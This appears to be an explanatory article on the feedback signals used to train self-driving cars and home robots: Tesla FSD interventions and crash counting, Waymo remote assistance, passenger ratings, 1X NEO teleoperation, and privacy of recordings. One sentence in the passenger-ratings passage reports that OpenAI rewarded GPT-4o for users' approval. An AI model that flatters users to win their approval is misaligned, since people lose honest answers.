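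Since version 14.3.3 of Tesla's FSD software, the car's screen has shown the distance since the last intervention, and an app records the longest streak, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. A driver 300 miles into a streak might put up with a clumsy lane change or wait a moment longer before braking. No published evidence shows that drivers do this, but if some do, Tesla will record fewer takeovers for mild faults and later takeovers for serious ones. The lack of a takeover will then be even weaker evidence of good driving.

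Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions for version 15, but Nedelea points out that the company didn't give the starting figure or the driving conditions. It is also unclear who decides which interventions count as critical. If Tesla counts them from the menu, the figure depends on which button drivers press.

Tesla makes a similar choice in its crash statistics, counting a crash under FSD if the system was on or had switched off within the previous five seconds, Reuters reports. US regulators require carmakers to report crashes up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off. If a driver takes over late, loses control and hits a barrier eight seconds after taking over, the crash belongs in the federal data but not in Tesla's count.

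### Cars with no driver

A car with nobody at the wheel can't record a driver's takeover, so its makers need other signals. When Tesla's robotaxis started in Austin, a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat while others watched remotely. The labellers in Utah could see in the videos when a remote monitor took over. These clips contain a correction, as a driver's takeover would, but the remote monitor saw the road only through the car's cameras.

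When a Waymo car can't determine how to proceed, for example at a road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker, who may indicate which lane is open or suggest a path. Waymo stressed in its 2024 description of the system that the car stays in control and doesn't have to follow the suggestion.

A request for help identifies a situation the car found difficult, and the answer may resolve one specific question. But a car that is confidently wrong doesn't request help, a weakness it shares with the robots in Fleet-DAgger. Fewer requests could therefore mean that the cars have become either overconfident or more capable. To find out which, the company would have to check a sample of rides without requests.

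Passengers can report some of the mistakes that the car doesn't recognise. A company can use even an unexplained low rating to choose which recordings to examine, as Waymo does with riders' reports. A company that does this doesn't have to train the policy on the ratings themselves, which avoids the problem OpenAI had when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' approval.

A complaint during the ride would be more precise than a rating afterwards. According to Teslarati, the code of Tesla's Robotaxi app in May 2026 included a feature for voice calls between passengers and remote operators about navigation or comfort, though it may not be in use. If passengers can make such calls, Tesla could match a complaint like "that was too fast" to the last few seconds of driving.

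| Signal | Who or what starts it | What it can teach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote takeover | A person watching the video | When to act and how to steer | Anything the cameras don't show |
| Request for assistance | The car | The answer to one specific question | Mistakes made with confidence |
| Passenger rating or complaint | The passenger | What felt wrong from inside | Dangers the passenger didn't notice |
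| Complaint from outside | A cyclist, pedestrian or other driver | How the car affects other people | Most incidents, because few people complain |

Takeovers by private owners can still influence how a driverless car drives. Tesla announced in its September release notes that FSD, the robotaxis and a feature that moves parked cars now use a unified model. If owners' preference for brisk driving affects that model, robotaxi passengers may get the same driving style and have no pedal to correct it.

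### Robots in the home

Makers of home robots have a harder problem, because most customers can't steer a robot arm through a task. One solution is to have an employee do it. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025. Owners can schedule a session in which a 1X employee remotely guides NEO through a chore it can't do alone, and the company uses the session to train the robot.

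Such a session may be closer to a demonstration than to a correction. The owner books it because the robot hasn't been trained to do the chore, so the employee may start with an untouched pile of laundry instead of a tangle left by the robot's mistakes. The recording would then lack examples of recovering from mistakes, which are the main advantage of corrections. 1X could collect these examples by letting the robot try first and having the employee take over when it fails.

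The owner's judgement of the result is a separate signal. An employee can confirm that every shirt is folded, but only the owner knows whether the shirts are in the right drawer. As with cars, a maker would have to decide which of these judgements should change the shared model and which, like the choice of drawer, should change only the robot in that home.

Remote help also lets a stranger see into the home. 1X said at the launch that owners have to approve each session and can mark areas as off limits, and that the software can blur people. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, also said that early buyers would have to accept sharing data, because the company couldn't improve the robot without it. People who object can choose not to buy the robot, but a buyer's children and visitors don't get that choice.

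### Who can see the recordings

Labelling gives more people access to the recordings. In 2022, journalists obtained images that test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had taken inside homes, including one of a woman on a toilet. Contract workers who labelled the images had shared them in online groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the people using these test versions had agreed to send it video.

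Former Tesla employees told journalists in 2023 that colleagues had similarly passed around recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Restricting access, as Tesla reportedly does with clips of near-misses, reduces this risk, but it also lets fewer people notice a pattern of dangerous failures.

Tesla's terms have required an owner's consent before the company collects camera clips for fleet learning, and owners could withdraw that consent on the car's touchscreen. The pedestrians, cyclists and neighbours in the clips have no such setting. In the European Union, data-protection law still applies to a recording with the name removed if someone could reasonably be expected to identify the person, for example from their face or voice.

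It is unclear what Tesla means by "anonymous", a word it used for voice notes in 2023 and again in the 2026 menu. Cihak points out that it wasn't clear whether the company would keep the audio or only a transcript, and a recording of someone's voice is less anonymous than text. Cihak also suggests that Tesla could block cars whose drivers misuse the notes, but the company would then need a way to tell which car had sent them.

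Fully anonymous feedback would also be less useful for training. Engineers couldn't tell whether 500 complaints about late braking came from 500 drivers or from five. They also couldn't adjust for a driver who takes over at every junction, or delete a person's recordings if they withdraw consent. A company could solve most of these problems by replacing each name with a random code and storing the list that matches codes to names separately. But as long as that list exists, someone at the company could use it to identify the drivers.
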